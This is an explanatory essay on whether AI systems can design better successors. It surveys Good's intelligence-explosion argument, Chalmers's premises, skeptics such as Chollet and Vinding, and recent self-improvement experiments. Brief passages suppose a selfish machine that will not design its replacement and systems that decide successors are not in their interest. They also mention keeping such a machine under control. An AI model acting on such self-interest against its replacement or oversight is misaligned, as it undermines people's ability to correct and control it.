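# Whether AI systems can design and build better successors, and what engineering knowledge that requires

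## What it means for an AI system to build its successor

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. A successor here is any new or modified AI system that an earlier system helped to design, train or test. In late 2026, people still choose most of the goals of this work and judge its results, while AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments. How much of the remaining work AI systems could take over depends on what knowledge is needed to build them and whether they can acquire it.

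In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system built to understand and modify itself. He also popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have invented it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the prospect on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI could improve itself quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms that trade with and learn from one another. By 2026 the leading companies were openly pursuing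 recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has named it as its goal and projects full AI researchers by 2028, according to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*.

Much of the debate concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how fast it happens. Authors measure this speed differently. Paul Christiano's 2018 test, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. An AI that quickly surpassed human ability in a laboratory would not count under this test until it affected world output.

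### How developers make a model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. A training program sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce those mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a model into stages, though in practice they overlap.

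Developers first gather text, code and images from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a standard form, which can take a lot of human labor. They then pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples, typically by training it to predict what comes next. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no practice in following instructions.

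Post-training gives the model practice. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever earned the reward more likely. The reward can reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check where one exists, such as running tests on code.

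Accounts differ on which training stage uses the most computing power. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, rates pretraining's use as high and post-training's as moderate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that over the past year the later stages have started to match and overtake general pretraining. That shift may not hold for smaller projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) for continued pretraining, about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning and only 763 for the released reinforcement-learning run.

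Developers evaluate the model throughout this process, alternating between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records that by mid-2026 they judged their leading models mainly on long tasks that require a series of actions, and less on sets of questions with fixed answers. Developers use test scores to guide the whole process, so a misleading test can lead them in the wrong direction.

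Finally, developers wrap the model in a harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and controls when it stops. A model that answers once and stops becomes an agent when a harness lets it act, see the result and act again. The same model can do much more in a good harness than in a poor one.

The recipe for a model (its data, code, settings and sequence of steps) comes from many trials, which can use more compute than making the final product. The Indic model's ledger leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a project to build a fully synthetic training corpus, includes them. The project used 16,044 GPU-hours, about 6,100 to produce the final corpus and the rest for exploratory development. An AI system building a successor would also need compute for its failed trials. The full cost of building a leading system from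 scratch is now hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Routes to a successor

An AI system can change its harness more easily than its other parts, because the harness is ordinary code and changing it requires no training. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent, which produces a child by adding a feature to its own code. The system scores the child on a coding test and stores it in an archive, from which it picks the parents of later children. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system uses test scores instead of proofs. Its underlying model keeps the same weights throughout, which presumably limits how much the system can improve this way.

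An AI system can also help to change weights by writing training examples, setting problems for itself or grading its own answers. A training program then uses these to adjust the weights. The improvement lasts, but it is limited by the quality of the examples and grades. A strong model can also teach a weaker one by supplying answers to imitate, which spreads abilities cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that this imitation cannot by itself push the best models further, because it needs a teacher that is already better.

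A more ambitious route is to improve the recipe for a new model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a "proposer" model to do this. It reads the recipe for a small language model and the results of earlier trials, then generates a change to the network's design, its training objective or the way its weights are updated. A second model turns the change into code. The researchers then train the small model from scratch and measure how much its prediction error falls.

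One such run, for a network with 486 million weights, takes about 45 GPU-hours. Training the proposer entirely on actual runs would have taken 25,600 of them and cost more than $16 million. So Lin and colleagues had another model predict the outcome of most proposals, and ran a selection of them to check the predictions. The proposer they trained was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Before this training, its suggestions made conventional language models worse on average. Afterwards, its average gain was more than two and a half times that of OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Sol, although it won only 57% of their direct comparisons. A system can evidently acquire skill at improving models separately from general ability, at least for small models and when someone trains it for the purpose.

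Designing better chips is the slowest way for an AI system to improve its successors. AI systems already help engineers lay out circuits, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and test programs, has found improvements to circuits in production chips. A better chip helps every later model, however it is trained. But manufacturing the chip takes physical work, which Genewein and colleagues note cannot speed up without limit, however quickly an AI system can design.

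### What makes improvement recursive

An AI system can improve AI without starting a repeating cycle of improvement. In 2022 one such system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time. The discovery could speed up later models, but it did not make the system better at finding further improvements. Similarly, the small language models in Lin and colleagues' experiments come out better but are far too weak to propose recipes of their own.

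Ordinary use of AI as a coding tool is harder to classify. When an engineer at an AI company asks a model to fix a bug in the training code, the current model contributes slightly to the next one, but the engineer is still doing what programmers at any software firm do. A single bug fix isn't enough to show whether the work is part of a recursive process. It becomes part of one if the next model is better at such tasks and takes on more of them, and if that in turn improves the model after it.

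Authors therefore define recursive self-improvement differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term "very inclusively", covering even cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that AI has not reached that point. Recursive self-improvement is thus already under way by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, though the two do not disagree about the facts.

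Some definitions depend on which part of the system changes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and simulated agents, counts an update as recursive when it changes the parts of the system that produce and accept updates, such as the reward code or the training pipeline. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly separate systems that improve against a fixed outside standard from systems that also revise the standard, and they place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed in the first group. Lermen uses Yudkowsky's stricter 2008 meaning, a running program that rewrites its own algorithm. That excludes most of what the companies are attempting, because they use AI to help train a new model rather than having a running model rewrite itself.

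Speed is another criterion. Researchers at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback at all, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Because usage varies, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical argument and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labor and training compute stayed fixed. Progress could slow down even if AI systems did all of the research, because new ideas could become harder to find.

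### Why a better system need not be a better improver

Every sense of the term that involves compounding requires the successor to be better at producing successors, and a higher score on ordinary tasks does not show that it is. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives a small numerical example. Two versions of a system, A and B, both score zero on a test, but any improver will raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. For example, A might be unable to program, while B programs well but saves its answers under the wrong file name. If a self-improving system is in state A early in its run and state B later, its early improver gains 0.1 and its later one gains 0.8. The two improvers are equally good, but the later one had an easier job, so the eightfold difference in gains does not show that the system got better at improving itself.

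A swap test can show whether a later improver is better than an earlier one. Both get the same starting system and the same budget, and the successors they produce are compared. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies that claimed a better improver, but only four had run the comparison from identical starting points. *Hyperagents* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence. It describes agents that rewrote their own code, and interprets the changes as the system "improving its own ability to improve". Such changes are a reason to expect a better improver, and a swap test would measure whether the system had become one.

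The *Darwin Godel Machine* rests on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also modify itself better, because self-modification is a coding task. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tests this with runs of the same system and finds partial support. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, yielded a working agent. When the original agent did all the editing, 33% did, and its rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. The self-editing agents were better than the original at changing increasingly altered code without breaking it. But better agents did not make more valuable edits, and the average change in score per edit declined over the generations. That decline could mean that the agents were not becoming better improvers, or that they had used up the easy fixes.

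## Good's argument that a better designer can design a better machine

The expectation that a more capable AI system will also be better at building AI systems goes back to I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could have it design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much larger sum would then probably buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and slightly more money would buy that of a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

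Later authors usually quote the version of 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward a theory of the brain, because he believed that people had to understand more about the brain or about thought before they could design such a machine. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he did not try to guess on what principles. The argument itself takes only three sentences, which amount to five steps:

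1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could do the same, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

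In the fourth step, Good writes "even better machines", but an explosion requires machines better than their designer. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but other authors often leave it out.

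### The missing step

A machine can be better than every person at designing machines without being able to design its own equal. Suppose engineers on another planet, a hundred times as skilled as any human engineer, built a machine twice as skilled as any human engineer and sent it here. It would design better machines than people can. But its makers were far better designers than it is, so there would be no reason to expect it to design a machine as good as itself.

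Good does not say what rules this case out. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the reason in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine of that quality is within the reach of human designers. A designer better than people can go beyond the best that people can design, so it can design something better than itself.

This reasoning also covers present-day models, even though a training program, not an engineer, sets their weights, because it depends on the ability to produce such a system by whatever means. A machine better than people at running the whole process could produce a better model the same way, perhaps without fully understanding the result.

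The argument still has a weakness. Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", which means one person at a time, but large companies build the leading AI systems, using other companies' chips and decades of published research. A machine could surpass every engineer at such a company and still be a worse designer than the company as a whole.

### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers divides the route from human to far greater intelligence into stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

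1. People will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Chalmers sets a loose time limit for each premise, centuries for the first and decades for the others. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial.

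Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it too. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half.

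The second premise depends on how people create the first human-level AI. Chalmers says they must use an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, is not extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is still no more intelligent than the original brain. Training a weak model to imitate a stronger one also seems not to be extendible, since the weak model stops improving once it matches the stronger one.

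If the only route to human-level AI were of this kind, people could build machines as intelligent as themselves but not more intelligent, and Good's argument would have no ultraintelligent machine to start from. Chalmers replies that the delay would probably be temporary, because emulated brains, running faster than biological ones or working in large groups, could search for an extendible method. He also expects ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. Developers have extended machine learning, the method behind the models of 2026, many times with more data, more compute and new stages of training. That record supports the premise, though it can't show that extension will remain easy at every level.

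Chalmers's third premise contains Good's explosion. He argues that the first AI+ system, AI₁, can create a significantly more intelligent AI₂, which can create AI₃, and so on until the series reaches AI++. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument.

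Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version that does without it. Let G be any ability that one can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and let G(x) be the amount of it that system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. The argument then has two conditions:

- People can create a system with more of the ability than they have, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
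- G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If one system is a 10% better programmer than another, the best programmer it can create is at least 10% better than the best that the other can create.

Suppose people create a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. By the proportionality condition, the best programmer this system can create is at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can create. The best that people can create is at least as good as the system, because people created it. The system can therefore create a successor at least 1.1 times as good as itself, and the same reasoning applies to that successor. At this rate, programming ability passes 100 times the human level in the forty-ninth generation.

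This version of the argument depends on the relation between G and G′. Ordinary tests of an AI system measure G, while a swap test comes closer to measuring G′, so a rising score on coding tests is not enough to support the argument. An explosion in programming ability would also matter little to the rest of the world unless other abilities, such as skill at science, rose with it. Chalmers treats it as an open question whether these abilities are correlated strongly enough, though he suspects they are.

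### Making something more capable than its maker

The machines in a factory are usually more complicated than the things they make. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether this has to be so. He concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, so each generation is worse than the last. Machines above that threshold, he argued, can reproduce themselves and can also have descendants more complicated than they are.

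He supported this with a design for an abstract machine that has a coded description of itself, a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier. The description cannot include a full copy of itself, just as a box cannot contain another box of the same size. So the constructor builds a new machine without a description, and the copier then gives it a copy of the parent's. The offspring can then reproduce too. Living cells similarly use DNA as instructions for making proteins and also copy it for the next cell.

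The separate description allows complexity to grow. If an error changes the description, the constructor builds a different machine and the copier passes the change on to later generations. Von Neumann also included a component that does work unrelated to reproduction. Errors in the description of this component leave the offspring able to reproduce, so additions can accumulate there.

Von Neumann set the machine in a grid of cells, each of which has 29 possible states and changes according to the states of its neighbors. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using 32 states. The body of their machine took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion steps to reproduce once. Such machines hardly evolve in practice, because most errors destroy them. The design proves that it is logically possible for a machine to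 have more complex descendants. But random errors supply the changes and selection determines which survive, so the parent does not design its descendants.

Deliberate self-improvement is a harder test, and AI researchers had been failing it for decades when Hall (2007) reviewed the subject in *Self-improving AI*. Self-improvement was one of the seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. Researchers then built a series of learning programs, but each stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical ideas, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own search rules. Many researchers concluded that a machine could not improve itself without limit, and they called the idea that it could the "bootstrap fallacy".

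Hall gives two further arguments for their view. The first is that chimpanzees learn, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans might have a similar limit at a higher level. The second is that every learner has to favor some kinds of explanation over others. A stronger bias of this kind makes the learner faster but narrows the range of things it can learn. A learner quick enough to be useful might therefore never be general enough to go on improving itself.

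In his answer, Hall distinguishes unlimited self-improvement from two abilities that are easy to confuse with it. A mind that can build its equal may still be unable to build its superior, and a fast mind may have the same limits as a slow one. Hall estimates that ten years of ordinary hardware progress would let a human-level AI run a thousand times faster, fast enough to take a college course in ten minutes. This speed would be extremely useful, but it would not by itself mean that the AI could learn anything a slower one could not.

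Hall then considers several examples of open-ended improvement and finds science the most convincing. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may cling to a wrong theory for life. The scientific community replaces its members and eventually its theories, and has no apparent limit on what it can learn. Hall argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

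This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must always stall early, because science has not. It is less convincing as proof that there is no limit, since science could have a ceiling it has not yet reached. It also changes what Good's argument requires. Hall infers that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than Vinge and others had feared. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming came early, and AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them.

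### Whether greater intelligence brings greater design ability

Very intelligent parents have children by the same method as everyone else, and their intelligence gives them no way to make each generation smarter than the last. Intelligence helps a designer only if the designer also has a method whose results improve with intelligence. The intelligence explosion assumes that designers have such a method, and Chalmers's extendible method is meant to be one. The science fiction author Ted Chiang challenges the implicit assumptions of the intelligence explosion in a New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which Olsen describes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

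François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, makes a related objection from history. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he observes that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own. He also argues that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems everyone had thought unsolvable and take over the world.

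Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. He argues that humans differ too little from one another to reveal what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had observed only chimpanzees could conclude that no human would reach the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees had failed to build rockets.

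He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No person could have worked out the game's strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program reached a level far above theirs in three days. The limits of individual people clearly did not predict the limits of the machine in this case. Learning Go is easier than building AI, however, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and the program could easily play as many games as it needed.

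Yudkowsky's reply undermines Chollet's inference of a ceiling from human history, but it does not establish that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers offers some support for that claim. He notes that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have been enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is only one example, and Turing also had an education and colleagues that most people lacked.

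Hall suggests that the relation may involve a threshold. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, though he acknowledges that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. He speculates that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. If so, AI could progress for years with little sign of self-improvement before showing a great deal of it.

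A system's skill at designing AI can also be out of step with its general ability, as the results of Lin and colleagues' small proposer model and of the Darwin Godel Machine's coding agents show. These results suggest that the relevant ability is skill at designing AI, which a system might acquire well before it surpasses people in general, or might still lack when it is better than people at many other things. Neither result refutes Good, because his machine surpasses people at everything, including design.

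The remaining question is how much a system gains when it uses its cognitive abilities to improve those same abilities. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question of returns on investment. Good's argument includes no figure for these returns.

### One mind or a civilization with its tools

Another objection to Good's comparison with a single person is that single minds do not design machines at all. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of large groups of people working with computers. Naam's example was the chipmaker Intel. Its teams use computers to design the next generation of chips, and those chips make computers faster, so they can run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Intel has a direct feedback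 loop, but it grew more slowly as it got bigger, as did Google and most other large technology companies. Naam concluded that positive feedback does not always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback also develops.

Vinding, a philosopher, extends the argument to the whole economy. Even Intel depends on many other companies for its materials, equipment and power. People have always used their latest tools to help build the next ones, so machines that build machines would continue a familiar process. He doubts that human software engineers are the main limit on AI progress. Even if they were, a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents doing their work would soon make hardware production and energy the limits instead. An intelligence explosion would then require explosive growth across the economy. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but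 recent trends make him doubt that it will do so again.

Vinding also rejects the idea of a single threshold at which self-improvement takes off. He regards cognitive abilities as tools like any others, and thinks progress comes from many small advances that make one another possible. For example, better materials lead to better ways of harvesting energy, which lead to further knowledge and better materials. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly separates intelligence, meaning what one individual's mind can do, from "techne", the broader skill of solving problems with technology. If building AI systems takes techne, a machine that surpasses an individual's intelligence is not necessarily better than its builders at building AI systems.

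Chollet reaches the strongest conclusion of this kind. He expects civilization to produce AI systems more intelligent than any person, but he says such a system could not then build one greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". It would contribute to civilization as people do, and civilization would go on improving AI at roughly its present pace. In his view, human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that one can speed up any problem-solving process. He expects no explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

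In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that a single system cannot outdo a civilization. Garry Kasparov, while world chess champion, once beat thousands of people who were coordinating online, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that people work together inefficiently, partly because speech carries so little information. An AI system could have a much faster connection to its tools, and its developers could specialize it for programming, which evolution never did for the human brain.

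The chess match shows that adding people is a poor substitute for individual skill on some problems. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, and he did not need a factory or a laboratory to choose his moves. A large organization has more of an advantage on a task that requires both many kinds of expertise and physical experiments.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but could not run physical experiments any faster. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, and that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. These guesses illustrate how bottlenecks other than thinking speed could keep progress from speeding up a thousandfold but still leave a very large speedup, a possibility that both sides can accept.

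Yudkowsky also objects to treating all feedback loops alike. The neutrons in a nuclear weapon and the profits of an investor both form feedback loops, but the difference in speed between them matters a great deal. He notes that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks because people keep finding ways around them. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up in recent decades, but he attributes this mainly to human bureaucracy and would not expect the same of a single, unified AI.

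Good's argument can survive the objection that civilization is the real designer, but it has to change. Suppose that an organization of people, with certain tools, chips and supplies of energy, built the first machine. If every person in it were then replaced by a copy of a machine that does that person's job better, and nothing else changed, the new organization should be able to build a machine at least as good as the first, and probably a better one. Good anticipated part of this in 1962, when he suggested that machines could communicate closely enough to act as one, unlike human committees, which depend on "the slow medium of speech".

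The revised argument requires more than a machine cleverer than any individual. There must be enough copies to replace all the people involved, and the copies must work well together and match people at every essential job. A system that wrote code better than people but could not tell which experiments were worth running would leave the organization dependent on human researchers.

The revision also weakens the comparison with Intel. Better chips improved Intel's computers but barely changed its engineers' abilities. If machines did the engineers' work, each generation could improve the designers as well as their tools. But factories and power plants would take time to build, so Naam and Vinding's point still applies to how far and how fast a series of improvements could go.

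### One better successor or an unbounded series

The argument that AI systems could build one better successor is fairly strong once they can do all the work of the people who built them. It would fail if those people had already come close to the best possible design. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring human intelligence near such a limit.

A long series is harder to establish, because each system has to improve on the last by a large enough margin. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after that. If the gains keep halving, every machine is better than its designer and the series never ends, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good's conclusion that each machine can design a better one could therefore be true without an intelligence explosion.

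Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a limit. In 1962 he wrote that people might have to settle for machines with enormous memories and only modest intelligence, though he thought this unlikely. He added in a note that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organize, just as a business or a country can be too large.

An explosion in Chalmers's sense, however, requires his proportionality thesis to hold only for some type of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human ability. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he thinks small gains in intelligence are more likely to bring large breakthroughs, and that much faster machines could produce some of the same effects even if they were only slightly more intelligent.

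A series could also end because people or machines choose not to continue it. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. People might decide against building more intelligent systems or prevent others from doing so, and the systems might conclude that creating successors is not in their interest.

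In the most extreme version of the argument, each machine is faster as well as more intelligent than the last. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce a successor 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor needs one year to do the same, the next machine six months, and so on. Within four years there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics rule this out as a literal prediction. Ord shows that even growth heading towards such a point is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed for each full round of improvement would have to fall rapidly towards zero.

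## What a machine knows when it knows how it works

Good proposed in 1962 that people should teach a machine "its own construction" before asking it to design a better one. A machine could know at least four things about its own construction:

- the contents of a readable copy of itself, meaning its code and weights
- the training recipe that produced it
- the mechanism that training produced, meaning how the network turns an input into an output
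- which change would make it better

A system can have some of this knowledge without the rest. For example, it might be able to open the file that holds its weights but not to tell what any of them does.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel write that an intelligence explosion has "one absolute prerequisite", which is that an AI must become smart enough to understand its own design. They think a general AI would meet this prerequisite almost by definition, because it would have every kind of intelligence that people have, and by then some people would understand how to design one. They add that the AI must be skilled enough to work in an AI research laboratory. An AI that worked as a general household servant might not be, and progress would then still depend on how fast and how deeply people can think.

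Their argument assumes that the builders of an AI understand what they have built. Today's developers understand the training recipe but not the mechanism it produces. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how trained networks work inside, wrote on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in 2025 that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally. By then, developers had built a long series of better models without that knowledge.

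### Understanding without design, and design without understanding

Understanding how a mechanism works is not enough to improve it. Skeptics of self-improvement sometimes make this point by comparing an AI that understands itself to a car mechanic. A good mechanic may know what every part of a car does and be able to repair any of them, but have no idea how to design a better car. Repair restores a car to a known standard, while design also requires knowledge of things that are not in the car, such as other engines and materials, and of how a change to one part affects the others. For example, a bigger engine gives more power but may need stronger brakes.

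The comparison is weaker for a machine that can test many changes quickly. A mechanic who could build a thousand altered cars overnight and race them in the morning would probably find some improvements without any training in design.

*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the human genome to make a similar point about having a copy of oneself. People can buy their own genetic "source code" for a few thousand dollars, but no one has used it to start an intelligence explosion. Readers replied that the genome is an especially bad case. Biologists find DNA almost unreadable, and it would take years to see whether a change had produced a more intelligent person. DNA also describes the machinery that builds a brain, not the brain itself. One reader argued that the important difference is that living people cannot rewrite their brains, even if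 they can read their genes.

These replies suggest that DNA is more like a training recipe than a set of weights, since both DNA and a recipe specify a process that builds something able to learn. But people wrote the training code for other people to read. For a small language model, it can fit into a few hundred lines, and a researcher can test a change within hours. So although the genome case shows that having a copy is not enough by itself, a copy might still be more useful to a system that could read it, edit it and quickly test the result.

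A breeder, by contrast, can improve something without having a copy of it or understanding its mechanism. Farmers bred better cattle and wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. They chose which animals or plants to breed from and kept the offspring they preferred. All they needed was a process that produced varied offspring and a way to recognize the better ones. But because they didn't understand genetics, they could choose only among the variations that happened to appear, and they often got unwanted traits along with the ones they wanted.

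Understanding can also be partial. Another reader of *The first AI probably won't be very smart* gives the example of someone who builds race-car engines but knows almost nothing about the chemistry of fuel or the physics of metals. This reader would still rather drive that person's car than one with an engine designed by a room full of chemists and physicists. The engine builder understands how the parts work together, which is the right level of understanding for the job. Similarly, an AI system might learn which components of a model work well together without being able to explain what happens inside them.

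### A recipe without an explanation

People who build AI models know the recipe in detail, as the engine builder does, and have partial theories about why some recipes work better than others. But training produces the mechanism, and like the breeder, they judge the result mainly by testing it. Their success shows that building better models has not so far required understanding the mechanism. Lin and colleagues' proposer model is some evidence that the same holds for AI systems, because it found improvements by reading recipes and trial results, without examining any weights. This approach may eventually stop yielding improvements, and further ones may require a better understanding of what training produces.

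A system needs a working recipe, but not necessarily its own. A model does not automatically know how its developers made it, because companies keep much of the recipe for a leading model secret and gather most of the training data before they settle the later stages of training. Unless its developers give it the documents, a model may know more about the recipes other organizations have published than about its own. It could improve on one of those, but it would have to improve the recipe enough to match its own abilities before it could produce a better successor.

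A system that had its own training recipe would be in a stronger position, but that would not be enough either. If it followed the recipe exactly, with the same data and settings, it would get a model about as good as itself. It would also need the compute to run the training and the skills that engineers never wrote down.

The training program itself can find useful changes without understanding the mechanism. For each weight w, it calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the error L rises as w rises. In the simplest method, it then changes the weight according to the rule

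w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the program lowers the weight by 0.002. It makes such a change to billions of weights at once, and the error on the training examples usually falls a little.

So in a very narrow sense, developers have long had an automatic way to work out what to change. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights of a given network, on given examples, with a given definition of error. It does not show how to design a better network, collect better data or choose a better thing to measure. An AI system that builds a successor has to find these other kinds of improvement.

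### Whether software is easier to change than a brain

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying AI would create a feedback loop that human history lacks. People have accumulated knowledge and invented better ways to acquire it, but they could not change the basic design of their brains. An AI could use its knowledge to rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, such as the one that stores and retrieves its memories, and then use the improved algorithms for the next rewrite.

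The claim is easiest to accept for an AI that its programmers designed to be readable. Suppose it consists of separate modules, each with comments, documentation and perhaps a proof that it works correctly. A few modules are neural networks that nobody fully understands, but each is labeled with its function and the behavior that other modules can rely on. This AI could double the size of its memory or move to faster chips, start the altered version as a separate copy, and compare the two. If the copy failed, the original would still be running. The AI could do this without understanding the neural networks.

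Even this AI would not know in advance which changes would make it more intelligent. It might double its memory and find that it reasons no better than before. Its documentation would give it a large advantage over a brain surgeon by making many experiments easy and fairly safe, but it would have to get good ideas for experiments elsewhere. It might also fail to notice that a change was harmful if the effects were subtle or slow to appear.

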